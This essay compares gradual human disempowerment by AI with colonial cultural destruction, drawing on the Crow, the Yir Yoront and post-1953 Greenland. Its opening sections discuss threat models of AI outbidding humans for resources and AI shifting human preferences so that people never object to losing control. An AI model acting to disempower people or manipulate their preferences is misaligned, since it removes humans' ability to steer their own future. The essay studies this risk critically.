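# How humanity's displacement by AI would differ from colonial cultural destruction

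## The comparison and the six differences

AI displacement would mean AI systems taking over most of the work, decision-making and cultural production that humans now do, while humans are still alive. It has no precedent, so people who wonder what living through it would be like have turned to peoples whose way of life colonization destroyed, especially the Crow, a nation of hunters and warriors in the western United States. The buffalo disappeared, wars between tribes ended, and the US government confined the Crow to a reservation, all within one chief's lifetime. Many of the Crow survived, but some who had known the old way of life later said that nothing had happened since it ended.

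The Crow's experience may not be a warning for anyone else. Colonizers killed people, took their land and treated them as inferior. AI displacement might involve none of that, and people might agree to it one step at a time. It would also affect everyone, in every human society. A peaceful and prosperous handover to AI need not hurt people in the same way if violence and theft did the damage to the Crow, but it might if the damage came from losing the activities that gave life its point.

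### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Much of the current discussion starts from an argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. They first ask why markets and governments now give ordinary people roughly what they want. Part of the reason is that people deliberately exert control by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part is probably that institutions need people. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. Someone can buy a coffee because many strangers grow, ship and brew it for pay, and because the buyer has pay to spend.

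States also need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to school them and keep them fairly content, and a police officer can refuse an order. Beliefs and practices need people too. One that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a culture can become. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

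If AI systems do the work and the thinking better or more cheaply than humans, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that do not, and states fear falling behind their rivals. As wages shrink, households have less power to steer production through what they buy. Governments that live off oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and answer to them less, and a government that lived off taxes on AI profits would be in the same position. Automated police would not refuse orders. AI systems could make, spread and select songs, stories and ideologies, which could then survive without a human audience. All this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because each decision to hand something over to AI makes sense to whoever makes it.

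Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and use one institution to repair another, the repair often moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer needs them instead of on the labour market.

The process could end in two ways. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. In relative disempowerment, which is milder, human culture flourishes but no longer steers the wider world. Kulveit and colleagues compare this second outcome to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, share cultural knowledge through digital media and build stronger ties between tribes. In some ways their cultures are more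 expressive than ever, but they are marginal within the states around them. Human culture might become marginal in the same way within a culture that AI systems mostly produce. Kulveit and colleagues do not call this obviously bad, but they worry that people who cannot steer their culture will find it hard to pull back from addictive content or destructive ideas.

This comparison takes up one paragraph, cites a single book on Indigenous life in cities, and compares only end states. It leaves out the conquest that marginalised these peoples and what the generations in between went through. The tools that help their cultures flourish today also came partly from the society that conquered them, and humanity as a whole would have no such neighbouring society.

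AI displacement might also be less quiet than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback loop in their account reinforces the loss. Societies reflect on what is happening to them and organize against it, so Jedlička expects mobilization, counter-mobilization and possibly major conflict, some of it before the most capable systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues would say that those who resist would lose out to those who don't. That is persuasive for firms in a competitive market but less so for governments, which can sometimes bind each other by treaty. If Jedlička is right, AI displacement would look more like colonization than its gradual form suggests, though humans would do the fighting on both sides.

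*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) summarizes the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means that AI systems actively exercise power over people. Incapacitation means that they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and disenfranchisement means that they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Colonizers did all three to the Crow, whereas relative disempowerment could consist of disenfranchisement alone.

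### What the Crow lost

The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. Late in life, Plenty Coups told his story to a white writer, Frank B. Linderman, but would not talk about the reservation years. "When the buffalo went away the hearts of my people fell to the ground," he explained, and soon added, "After this nothing happened." Yet during those years he married, farmed, and testified before Congress. Lear asked how it could still be true that nothing happened.

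Lear bases his answer on the Crow practice of counting coups. A warrior earned honour through feats such as taking a living enemy's weapons, stealing a tethered horse from an enemy camp, or planting a special stick in the ground and defending that spot to the death. Boys trained for these feats, women gained honour from their husbands' record, and prayers were largely about war. On the reservation, a man could still plant a stick in the ground, but without wars between tribes, this could not count as a coup. Stealing a horse was now a crime handled by the police. Lear uses the term "cultural devastation" for the end of a way of life, after which acts that once had a point can no longer be performed or make sense.

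Lear explains the idea with the example of a restaurant. A customer orders her usual buffalo burger, and the waiter tells her that she ate the last buffalo a week ago. In another future there are no restaurants, so nothing anyone says could count as ordering. Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, calls the first case de facto impossibility and the second radical impossibility, and places the Crow in the second.

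In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Dreyfus (2009) objects that Lear has described only impossibility in both cases. The customer can miss her burger in either future, and she can miss restaurants too. Ordering the burger would become unintelligible to her only if she became a crusading vegetarian who could not conceive why anyone, including her earlier self, had ever wanted one. Lear uses "devastation" both for a way of life that has become impossible and for one that has become unintelligible. Dreyfus uses it only for the first and calls the second "collapse".

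A usable test from the objection is whether people still long for what they had. A translator who loses work to AI may miss it badly because they still understand why it mattered. The translator's grandchildren may not see why anyone took pride in that work, and their loss would be more complete even though they would not grieve over it.

Taylor points out that if all professional football or classical concerts vanished overnight, a player or violinist would suffer badly but could still be a spouse, a churchgoer or a campaigner. The roles in Crow life were not separable in this way. Taylor wonders what it means to be a father if you cannot pass on the skills of a warrior. On this view, losing a profession to AI is not much like what happened to the Crow. A closer parallel would require AI to change many parts of life together, including those people now turn to when work goes badly.

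### How writers on AI have used the comparison

*The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a study of an AI-generated "sacred" text, raises the possibility that AI could cause the devastation Lear describes by disrupting social relations, art and religion together. It also treats the making and reading of the text as a small sign that AI could help people create meaning again.

A 2026 blog essay, *When the buffalo went away*, is much blunter: "Slow takeoff means that all of this is going to happen to you." A slow takeoff is a rise of AI over years instead of days or weeks. The essay argues that even this would squeeze changes that used to take generations into one lifetime. Its author is optimistic about technology and expects many lives to keep getting better, but mostly not those of people now alive, who would watch one institution after another, perhaps including child-rearing, stop making sense. The evidence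 comes from Crow elders. The warrior Two Leggings said of the reservation years, "We just lived." Pretty Shield, a medicine woman, was ashamed of having struck a granddaughter who would not listen, and said: "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." These are a few old people's words, published through outsiders, so they are better evidence that the experience was possible than of how common it was.

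*On Radical Preservation* (2026), an editorial in the literary magazine The Point, argues that AI threatens the concept of merit. It likens merit to counting coups, because both settle what deserves honour or shame. People have always argued over who has merit. If machines offer to complete every task and nobody can tell whose work is whose, the editorial argues, that debate may stop making sense, and doing one's own work will look like a hobby, like using a typewriter. This loss would be closer to Dreyfus's unintelligibility than to unemployment.

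Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, answered a version of this worry in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), before either essay appeared. He writes that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and a well-fed technological society purposeless. He implies that they would have been wrong, and that people who now fear a life without work may be making the same mistake. He adds that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He himself enjoys swimming and playing video games, which produce nothing of economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. He finds it harder to answer how people would live once their labour is worth little than how they would find meaning.

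The remark is sound about how one society looks to members of another, but Plenty Coups had lived without the hunt for decades and was not just imagining it. The generation that lives through such a change can find life empty while its descendants find it full. The blog essay predicts more or less this, so it and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Relationships are a harder case, because Pretty Shield still had her granddaughter but had lost a shared idea of what a girl should grow up to be, and without it she could not persuade her granddaughter. If relationships depend that much on common purposes, people cannot safely rely on them for meaning once those purposes are gone. Taylor's contrast suggests that this dependence is weaker in modern societies, which makes Amodei's position stronger for a present-day office worker than it would have been for a Crow grandmother.

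### Six ways in which the situations could differ

Colonial destruction and AI displacement could differ as follows:

1. No violence: nobody uses force to push people out of their roles.
2. No contempt: nobody treats people as inferior in law, pay, schooling or daily dealings.
3. No dispossession: people keep their land, resources and livelihood, or receive an income in place of the livelihood.
4. Gradual consent: the change arrives in small steps, and people agree to the steps that affect them.
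5. Universal loss: it happens to all of humanity and not to one people among many.
6. No outside human culture: no human society escapes the loss, so none is there to oppress the losers, offer them new roles or record what they had.

The absence of violence, contempt and dispossession should make AI displacement gentler, because killing, humiliation and poverty cause suffering even when people's sense of meaning survives. People who worry about AI displacement generally agree that such a gentle version is conceivable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that humanity could permanently lose its influence while surviving and prospering, without any machine being hostile. It is less clear that dispossession would be absent. If AI takes people's work and nothing replaces their wages, they have been dispossessed of their livelihoods. Some critics, many of them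 Indigenous, say that the AI industry is already colonial in how it takes and whom it ignores.

Consent should also soften the change, since people who choose each step can keep what they care about most and have time to adjust. But individuals' consent to the steps that affect them differs from a people's collective consent to the combined result. There is already evidence of individual consent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found users taking complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions and apparently following them word for word. A user who accepts such a script agrees to send one message to a partner or a boss, not to live in a society where AI settles most personal questions. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that even collective consent to cultural change would mean little, because AI could shift the preferences by which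 people judge the change, and they might never feel a loss to object to.

The Crow did have some choice. Plenty Coups led them into farming and into an alliance with the United States. He explained the alliance as the only course that might save their country. It was a collective decision made under heavy pressure, with no good alternative. Competition between firms and states could put people under similar but milder pressure, so consent is a matter of degree in both situations.

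The lack of an outside culture, by contrast, is a reason to think displacement by AI would be worse. Outsiders did terrible things to the Crow, but the list already counts those as violence, contempt and dispossession. Apart from those harms, having an outside society was mostly useful. Plenty Coups told young Crow to go to universities and learn what the whites knew, and the delegations of tribal attorneys he led to Washington successfully lobbied to keep large territories. Farming was an existing role that people could take up. Linderman wrote down the old way of life. A humanity displaced by AI would have no other human society to learn from or appeal to. It might not even be able to tell how far its displacement had gone. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of the systems they would like to measure have no external point of reference.

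If everyone loses the same thing, nobody has to live as part of a defeated minority beside a confident majority, and the losers include all the voters, officials and engineers who might do something about it. But there is also no one who could consider the loss worthwhile. The Point's editors make this their main objection to the Crow analogy. An outsider could, disputably, see the end of Crow culture as a loss justified by progress toward a freer society. If AI displaces humanity itself, the editors argue, people lose the capacity for thought and judgment that lets them have shared ideals at all. Lear's later work on human extinction addresses the related subject of an ending that everyone shares.

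### Loss of meaning and despair

Loss of meaning is the loss of activities and standards that gave a life its point. Despair is a state of mind, and researchers look for it in signs such as suicidal thoughts. Lear deliberately reads Plenty Coups's remark that "the hearts of my people fell to the ground" as a claim about the world, namely that nothing could any longer count as an event by Crow standards. The remark sounds like a description of depression, but a psychological diagnosis would make it a report of how Plenty Coups felt.

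Despair and the loss of standards for a good life can occur separately. A bereaved or hungry person can despair while still knowing what a good life would be. On Lear's account, Plenty Coups lost those standards but did not despair. He had what Lear calls radical hope, a confidence that some good way of living would come although nobody yet had the concepts to describe it. If Sahoo is right about AI and culture, whole populations could lose meaning while reporting that they feel fine.

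The two are still connected. Taylor lists demoralization, alcohol and drug abuse, domestic violence and children leaving school among the usual consequences when a culture closes down and nothing counters them. Lear thinks a community has to avoid despair before it can invent new purposes, so despair may turn a temporary loss of meaning into a lasting one.

### What other cases can show

Several historical cases lacked some features of colonization. Missionaries gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront of northern Australia as a useful gift. Living conditions in Greenland improved after 1953. Meiji Japan's own leaders ended the samurai way of life, and speakers of many small dialects have given them up family by family. AI has overtaken Go players and mathematicians without a conqueror.

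A single well-documented case in which the harm occurred without a given feature of colonization shows that the feature was not necessary for the harm. The feature may still cause harm where it is present, just as lightning can burn down a house even though houses also burn without it.

Showing that despair can spread without either one of two features does not show that it can spread when both are missing. Suppose one people suffered contempt without violence, another suffered violence without contempt, and despair spread in both. Neither feature was necessary, but despair might still require at least one of them. If so, AI displacement might not cause despair if it lacked both. A case in which several features were missing at once is therefore more useful evidence than several cases that each lacked one.

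The cases are few and not a random sample, since historians and anthropologists are drawn more to collapses than to changes that people coped with well. Within each case, several things usually changed together. The Crow lost the buffalo, their wars and their freedom to move within a short period, and nobody can say how much of the harm came from each. The records of harm also vary from case to case, from suicide statistics to an anthropologist's impressions to what an old man told his biographer. Suicide rates can miss a loss of meaning that people bear quietly, and someone who laments the old days may not be in despair. If a people lost its sense of purpose without any violence, that is evidence that violence was not necessary for that loss, but it doesn't show whether violence would have been necessary to drive them to despair.

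## Steel axes among the Yir Yoront: a useful gift and a predicted collapse

The Yir Yoront lived by hunting and gathering on the western side of Cape York Peninsula, in the far north of Australia. By the early 1930s, Anglican missionaries were handing out steel axes, which lasted longer than the stone axes the Yir Yoront made. Nobody had to accept one. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months in the region between 1933 and 1935, and in a chapter of *Human Problems in Technological Change* (1952) he predicted that steel axes and similar goods would bring down the whole culture. If he was right, a useful gift can destroy what gives a people's life meaning. A generation later, another anthropologist, John Taylor, went to find out whether the prediction had come true. He described what he saw in his thesis, *Of acts and axes* (1984), and in a later paper, *Goods and Gods*.

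### The stone axe in Yir Yoront life

Any man could make a stone axe with a few simple tools, once he had a piece of stone for the head. Women used axes most, because they cut the firewood, which burned all day for cooking and all night to keep off mosquitoes and cold. People also needed axes to build huts for the wet season, make other tools and get food. The only two uses reserved for men were gathering wild honey, the food the Yir Yoront prized most, and making secret objects for ceremonies.

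Only men owned axes, so a woman or child who wanted one, perhaps several times a day, had to borrow it from a man and return it in good condition. A woman had to say "your axe" or "his axe", never "my axe". Kinship determined whom she could ask. A wife went to her husband, and an unmarried woman to her older brother or father, but hardly ever to her mother's brother. No two Yir Yoront dealt with each other as exact equals, and Sharp thought the constant borrowing reinforced these differences in rank. Spears and fire-making sticks also belonged to men, but women did not borrow them, so the axe was the object that most often reminded people of the authority of men over women and of the old over the young.

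The flat coastal country had no stone suitable for axe heads, so they came from quarries 400 miles to the south, through a long chain of trading partners. Spears tipped with stingray barbs travelled the other way. A Yir Yoront man gave about a dozen spears for one axe head, but 150 miles further south a single spear was enough. Partners did most of their trading in the dry season, at big gatherings for initiations and other ceremonies. The need for stone thus gave a man allies well outside his own group and one more reason to attend these gatherings.

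The axe also had a place in myth. The Yir Yoront had about two dozen clans, and children joined their father's. Each clan had many totems, including animals, stars, tools and activities such as eating and fighting. Myths about the clan's ancestors explained why these belonged to it. The stone axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. Anyone could chop wood with an axe, but only men of this clan could display one or mime its use in a ceremony. The Yir Yoront believed that ancestral beings had set up the world and that present life copied theirs, so a man made his spears in a certain way because his ancestor had.

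Sharp noticed that this belief was more flexible than it sounds. One man was left-handed and had a broken wrist and a blind wife, and he believed all of this was so because it had been true of his ancestor. People were evidently revising the myths to fit the present without noticing.

### Sharp's prediction

The steel axe did not make the Yir Yoront better off. *The Revolution of the Ax*, an essay about farmers who clear tropical forest, describes how steel changed the whole rhythm of their work. But the Yir Yoront had no fields to clear, and they used the new axe for little more than the old one. Sharp remarks, rather condescendingly, that they spent any time they saved sleeping. He saw the axe damage their relations with each other.

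Missionaries gave out steel axes at festivals, in return for odd jobs, and as rewards to people they thought deserving. Women, young men and even children received them, so a woman could now say "my axe". Many older men stayed away from the mission because they knew how harsh white people could be. Such a man might own only a stone axe and have to ask his wife or son for a steel one. He could also lose his advantage over a trading partner who lived closer to a supply of steel, and he had less reason to travel to the big ceremonies. He had once depended on his own skill and a partner he knew, but anyone who wanted a steel axe from the mission depended on a missionary whose choices he could not predict.

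Older men lost authority, but women and young men may have been glad to escape it. Sharp himself writes of "a major gain in independence" for the people who used to borrow axes. AI could have a similarly mixed effect where it frees people from having to ask experts or superiors for help.

Sharp expected the fatal damage to come in the myths. No myth established whether the steel axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, which had the stone axe, or to the Ghost clan, to which people had already assigned Europeans and many of their goods. Meanwhile, new objects kept arriving. Taylor traces Sharp's reasoning to his 1937 doctoral thesis, which treats land, society and myth as one system in which no part can change without changing the rest. Such a system could absorb a little novelty, but a few severe shocks would make it collapse, even in a society "beyond the range of European guns and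 poison". The theory is directly relevant to AI displacement because it holds that this collapse doesn't require violence.

By 1952 Sharp had turned the theory into a definite prediction. The myth-makers would fail to keep up, and people would abandon their totemic beliefs entirely. The steel axe, he wrote, was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". People would become anxious about the future, and might turn to sorcery or sink into the apathy he had seen among Aboriginal groups further south. A missionary who understood this could then help them build a new set of beliefs.

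He had some evidence that the process had begun. People were holding fewer of the yearly ceremonies meant to keep food plants and animals plentiful. Men who craved tobacco let their wives sleep with others in exchange for it, in ways that broke kinship rules. The population was shrinking both in the bush and on the mission, and he did not think new diseases explained it. But he admitted that the steel axe was one of many changes happening at once and that nobody could separate its effects from the rest. He used the axe to stand for European goods in general.

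### What Taylor found at Edward River

Sharp's essay became a classic, and many readers assumed that the culture it describes had disappeared. Taylor worked at Edward River, a former mission settlement, between 1968 and 1975 and again in 1988. About 280 people lived there when he arrived. Most came from groups neighbouring the Yir Yoront, including two that Sharp had studied and his prediction covered equally. Most of the Yir Yoront had gone to Kowanyama, an older and larger mission 65 kilometres to the south, so Taylor's results are better evidence about Sharp's theory than about the Yir Yoront.

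Taylor found parts of the older culture still in place, although the spread of Christianity had seemed to confirm the predicted collapse. Missionaries had baptised some 270 people by 1967, and church records from 1962 imply that each confirmed Christian took communion about 30 times a year. Then the state took over the settlement from the church, and by the time Taylor arrived, church attendance had dropped sharply. Children and adults could still name their main totems without hesitation. He could map the sites of mythical events and match them to Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them.

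People had also made myths to explain what was new. In one that Taylor recorded in 1969, the ancestors travel east to learn to be like white people, and God teaches them from books. They find letters and pencils too hard and ask to go home. God takes back the books and the guns, tells them to make spears and hunt wallabies, and sends them off with tobacco, sugar and bread. The story's owners had added it to the start of an older saga about the origin of spear fighting.

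Another myth tells of two brothers who set fire to a huge grass hut while the guests at an initiation slept inside. The people who jumped out first, unburnt, were white. Those who came out a little burnt were Chinese or of mixed descent, and those with worse burns became the ancestors of other Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders. Taylor thinks someone added the four sentences explaining the races to an old myth, because the rest makes sense without them. People also identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a creator in their own myths who lived in the sky and came down to earth on a magical rope.

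They didn't need a myth for everything, either. When Taylor asked where the mythical site for the feral pig was, a man told him there must be one somewhere and it probably belonged to a white man. In 1971 a friend from Edward River visited Taylor in Brisbane and wondered whether the tall buildings had been made by humans or came "from story", meaning from mythical events. Taylor assured him that humans had made them. Then they drove over the city's largest bridge, and Taylor mentioned that it was called the Story Bridge, forgetting how this would sound. (It is named after a Mr Story.) His friend decided that the bridge must have grown up like a mangrove, and the rest of Brisbane no longer puzzled him.

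The most elaborate invention was the "house opening", a ceremony that lets another family move into a dead person's house. Before the mission, mourners laid a corpse on forked poles until it decayed, carried the dried remains around with them, and closed the land where the person had died. The missionaries banned this and insisted on immediate burial. People couldn't close the ground the settlement stood on, so they abandoned the dead person's house instead. This was practical while houses were made of palm thatch, but not once the government put up prefabricated ones, so people developed the house opening. Dancers lead a procession around the house, and relatives rush inside to weep, stamp and bang on the walls. After a feast, painted dancers act out myths, usually ones that belonged to the dead person. People at Edward River often told Taylor, "We follow on from old custom." Some of the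 dancing comes from the old initiation ceremonies and some from the Torres Strait Islanders.

Some things did disappear. The last large initiation took place in 1946. Its dances are still performed at house openings, but the openings do not initiate boys into manhood. People also stopped performing the rites for food plants and animals. Most of their food now came from the settlement store, and they had come to believe that the bush would provide plenty without ritual. The Yir Yoront language was still one of the main languages at Kowanyama when Taylor wrote his thesis, but by 1991 it had about 15 speakers, and it has probably died out since.

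Taylor's account of Edward River also includes widespread alcohol abuse, fights that quite often ended in a killing, rape, theft, and neglect of children and old people. He says that tradition had no remedy for these problems, and he does not try to explain them. The old beliefs were still strong, so the problems did not depend on people abandoning them. That counts against reading them as a late form of the collapse Sharp predicted, comparable to the social problems that grew in Greenland while living conditions improved. A Queensland law of 1971 that allowed beer canteens on Aboriginal reserves offers a more ordinary explanation. When drink caused trouble, people scolded each other by saying, "We don't have the story for that thing," so their system of meaning could still describe the problem even though it did not protect them from it.

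### Why the prediction failed

Taylor traces Sharp's mistake largely to a single list of the totems of the Freshwater/Rain clan, which had about 40 people and owned less than 6 per cent of the land Sharp studied. The clan had more than 220 totems, including parts of the body and emotions such as shame, and shared fewer than 8 per cent of them with other clans. If all 26 clans had similar lists, they would have had about 5,000 totems between them. That would amount to a catalogue of everything in the world, and any object missing from it would be a serious problem. But Taylor could not find any clan with nearly so many totems. He never collected a new list from the Freshwater/Rain clan, so he cannot say whether it was unusual or whether people had forgotten most of the totems in 35 years.

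Taylor prefers an interpretation closer to how Edward River people speak. For them, a totem is a label for something that happened in a myth at a particular place, and owning that part of the myth gives a clan its right to the land. Such a system does not have to cover everything, so steel axes and white people can exist without a totem, just as the feral pig can. He thinks the strange behaviour Sharp saw came from a passing worry about getting a regular supply of European goods. People solved that problem by asking the Anglicans for a mission.

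This explanation is convincing about the beliefs, but less so about why men at Edward River still owned the axes, since the upset to authority did not depend on any theory of totems. Sharp also had reason to doubt his conclusion in 1952. He had met a man whose myths had adjusted to account for a broken wrist, yet he assumed that people who could revise their past that easily could not do the same for steel axes. He was right that tools, rank and myth were closely connected, but a change in one would not necessarily wreck the others. The connections may even have helped, because a large body of stories gives people many ways to fit in a new one.

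### How much force was involved

The missionaries did not force anyone to take an axe, but people had reasons to fear white men. In 1864–65 the brothers Frank and Alick Jardine drove cattle up the peninsula, and at the Mitchell River their party shot at least 30 Aboriginal people who tried to stop them. *Battle of Mitchell River*, a local history page from About the North, describes two massacres there and gives an estimate of 38 dead, but adds that the real number may be much higher. The anthropologist Nonie Sharp reported in 2002 that the memory was still fresh among people at Kowanyama. Lauriston Sharp wrote that nobody he spoke to 70 years after the violence remembered it, but his informants may have preferred not to discuss it with a white visitor.

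The violence matters to Sharp's argument. Older men lost control of axes partly because they avoided the mission, and they avoided it partly because of what they knew about white people. A gift from people with no history of violence might have weakened the older men's authority less.

Cattle stations took up land around the lower Mitchell River from the 1880s, and Taylor repeats reports that their stockmen kidnapped children for labour. A Queensland law of 1897 then allowed the government to reserve much of the coast for Aboriginal people. This kept most cattle farmers out, so the people in Taylor's study could go on living in their own country. In 1905, missionaries who came to the Mitchell River told Aboriginal people there that they did not want to make them like white men. In the same speech, the missionaries told them not to kill cattle, steal or fight, and promised to protect those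 who behaved well.

The Edward River mission was more consensual. Local people had asked for a mission, and the people responsible for the site agreed when it opened in 1938. Within four years, nearly everyone still living in the bush had moved to a settlement. They gave collective consent of a sort, but Taylor thinks they had little idea of what the missionaries wanted them to become. The missionaries banned the exposure of corpses and suppressed the fights through which mourners had settled grievances and accusations of sorcery. Until the law changed in 1971, a settlement's manager could send a resident to jail by written order. Taylor describes Edward River as a "total institution", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for places such as prisons and asylums that control nearly every part of their inmates' lives.

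The Yir Yoront had thus suffered violence and still faced contempt, though there was less dispossession than in most of colonial Australia. This makes the survival of their beliefs more impressive. Sharp had expected the goods alone to destroy those beliefs, but they survived both the goods and a good deal of coercion. Because of this history, the drinking and killing at Edward River are not evidence of what a new technology does by itself.

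### What follows for AI

The warnings about AI in *When the buffalo went away* and *The Xeno Sutra* resemble Sharp's prediction, and they may be right. But Sharp knew the Yir Yoront and had a detailed theory of how their culture fitted together, and he was still wrong about the culture's central belief. People who argue that AI will destroy meaning because everything in a society is connected should probably be less confident.

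The steel axe is a weak test of AI displacement in one respect, because people still had to do the work. Women went on cutting firewood and men went on gathering honey. The settlement store is a closer parallel, because it took over part of the work of providing food. The rites for food plants and animals then lost their purpose and people gave them up, and Taylor reports no mourning for them. This was a real loss of meaning that nobody imposed by force, but it was a small one. In Lear's account, the Crow lost the activities that the rest of their life was organized around. People at Edward River could still hunt and visit the places in their myths, but AI could take over far more than the store did.

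Taylor's thesis also describes something close to relative disempowerment. The Queensland government wanted and expected Edward River to become an ordinary country town that ran its own affairs, but that prediction failed too. People kept some of their most basic values and left much of the management to outsiders, who now had a permanent place there. This example is better documented than the brief comparison with Indigenous North Americans in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and less cheerful. The culture was inventive and its members found it convincing, but it had little power over the settlement's budget or the laws that allowed beer in.

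Edward River people also had an outside culture to rely on, which humanity would lack. They could leave pigs, bridges and alcohol to white people, who presumably had the stories for them. People displaced by AI might instead say that the AI companies or the AI systems understand the machines, much as many people already think about aircraft and medicines. That might make the machines seem less strange, but it would not settle what humans should do with themselves once machines do most of the work. Edward River people had to answer a similar question, why white people had guns and books and they did not. They still had spears and country to hunt in, and in their story the ancestors tried the white people's way, found it too hard and asked to go home.

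## Greenland after 1953: better living conditions and rising suicide

Edward River had about 280 people, too few for useful statistics on despair. Greenland has about 56,000 people, roughly nine in ten of them Inuit, and a register of every death since 1968. Denmark ruled the island as a colony until 1953, then made it part of the kingdom and modernized it within a generation. Every town got a hospital, and deaths from tuberculosis became negligible. The Inuit kept their language, their majority and nearly all their land. Yet suicide, which had been very rare, became one of the leading causes of death.

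*Health Aspects of Colonization and the Post-Colonial Period in Greenland* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2016) calls the colonization of Greenland "benign" compared with others. It concludes that subtle pressures can damage mental health, as can extreme ones such as genocide or the loss of a language. If this is right, a people can fall into despair even when nobody attacks them or takes what they own, and gentle displacement by AI could have the same result. But the paper was written before the worst of what Danish doctors had done in Greenland became public.

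### What the Inuit kept and what Denmark built

Colonization began in 1721, when the missionary Hans Egede landed near what is now Nuuk, the capital. During the eighteenth century, Christianity replaced the Inuit religion on the west coast, and traders persuaded seal hunters to exchange blubber and fur for tobacco, coffee, sugar and cloth. The colonizers enslaved nobody, and settlers did not take over the land. Danes made up only 4.4 per cent of the population in 1950 and rarely stayed for good. A newspaper in Greenlandic first appeared in 1861, and virtually everyone still speaks the language. Bjerregaard and Larsen add that Canada sent Inuit south for tuberculosis treatment and put children in notorious boarding schools, while Denmark had no such system. Greenlanders did lose land in at least one serious case, in 1953, when the Danish authorities moved more than a hundred people out of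 their settlement at Thule, in the far north, because of an American air base.

Life in the colonial period was still often terrible. In 1800, smallpox killed 357 of the 400 people in one community. Almost every winter, people got so hungry that they ate their skin clothes, boot soles and kayak covers.

The old economy was already changing before 1953. Early in the twentieth century the sea warmed, cod arrived in huge numbers, and some hunters took up commercial fishing. After the Second World War, a Danish commission planned a larger fishing industry and supported migration to the towns. The share of the population living in villages fell from at least half in 1950 to 15 per cent in 2014. Danish workers came to build and run the new Greenland, and by 1975 Danes were 19 per cent of the population. The colonial authorities had banned the sale of alcohol to ordinary Greenlanders. General sale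 became legal in 1955, and by 1960 people in Greenland were drinking more per head than people in Denmark.

Greenlanders gained home rule in 1979 and self-government in 2009, but Danes made most of the important decisions in the decades when life changed fastest. Many Greenlanders wanted doctors, houses and wages, but few had any say over how quickly other changes would follow, so the process fell somewhere between force and consent.

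### A century of suicide figures

The earliest figure in *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2015) is a Danish doctor's estimate of 2.3 suicides per 100,000 people a year at the beginning of the twentieth century. The paper also reports that doctors recorded one suicide among the Inuit between 1951 and 1959, then 23 in the next five years. *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2023) calculates the rates from 1970 on.

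| Period | Suicides per 100,000 Inuit a year |
|---|---|
| Early twentieth century | 2.3 (estimate) |
| 1960–64 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 28.7 |
| 1980–84 | 100.0 |
| 1985–89 | 120.5 |
| 1995–99 | 102.4 |
| 2010–14 | 88.2 |
| 2015–18 | 81.3 |

The early figures may be too low, because health records before the 1970s were patchy. But the rate more than quadrupled between 1970–74 and 1985–89 within a single register, and police records agree fairly well with it, so better record-keeping can't account for the rise. The later fall overstates the improvement, because Greenland had unusually many young people in the 1980s, and young people there have the highest risk. When Seidler and colleagues adjusted for age, the rate stayed at around 100 from the late 1980s until about 2004.

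There has been little improvement since. Wille (2026), in *Naalakkersuisoq*, reports from the Greenlandic parliament that fewer than 40 people died by suicide in 2023, between 40 and 50 in 2024, and 50 in 2025. Fifty deaths among 56,000 people is a rate of nearly 90 per 100,000. Denmark, with about six million people, had 502 suicides in 2025, according to B.T.'s *Færre dør ved selvmord i Danmark* (2026), or between 8 and 9 per 100,000. *Beyond geopolitics* (2026), an editorial in a Lancet journal, gives an age-adjusted rate of 71.3 for Greenland and puts it at almost ten times Denmark's.

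Hunger and epidemics apparently did not cause many suicides in the colonial period, at least not many that anyone recorded. Neither did the loss of the old religion on the west coast, where most people lived and Christianity had taken over long before 1900. Both facts are evidence against any simple link between suicide and either hardship or the end of a belief system.

From 1970 to 2018, the suicide rate was highest among men aged 20 to 24, at 387 per 100,000, and then fell with age. Among women, it peaked at 96 per 100,000 between the ages of 15 and 19. Bjerregaard and Larsen found that the rate began to rise as the generations who had grown up after 1950 came of age, and that people born later died by suicide at younger ages. Among people over 30, the rate hardly depended on when they were born.

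So the people at highest risk were mostly the children and grandchildren of those who had spent their best years hunting seals and then watched that life end. This weakens the hope, raised in connection with the Crow, that one generation finds life empty after such a change but its descendants find it full. The older Greenlanders may have lost more of what gave their lives a point, but they had once known how to live well by some standard, while many of the young had perhaps never had a workable one. The deaths are consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that the young suffered from what was going on in their homes.

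### Nuuk recovered and the east did not

Modernization reached different parts of Greenland at different times. In Nuuk, which modernized first, the suicide rate rose early, to more than 150 per 100,000 in the 1980s, and then dropped to around 60 in the 2000s. In the other west-coast towns, it climbed until the late 1980s and stayed high. The west-coast villages started with low rates and slowly caught up with the towns. In East Greenland, which Denmark colonized only in the late nineteenth century, the rate reached about 300 per 100,000 in 1995–99 and was still three times the national rate in 2015–18.

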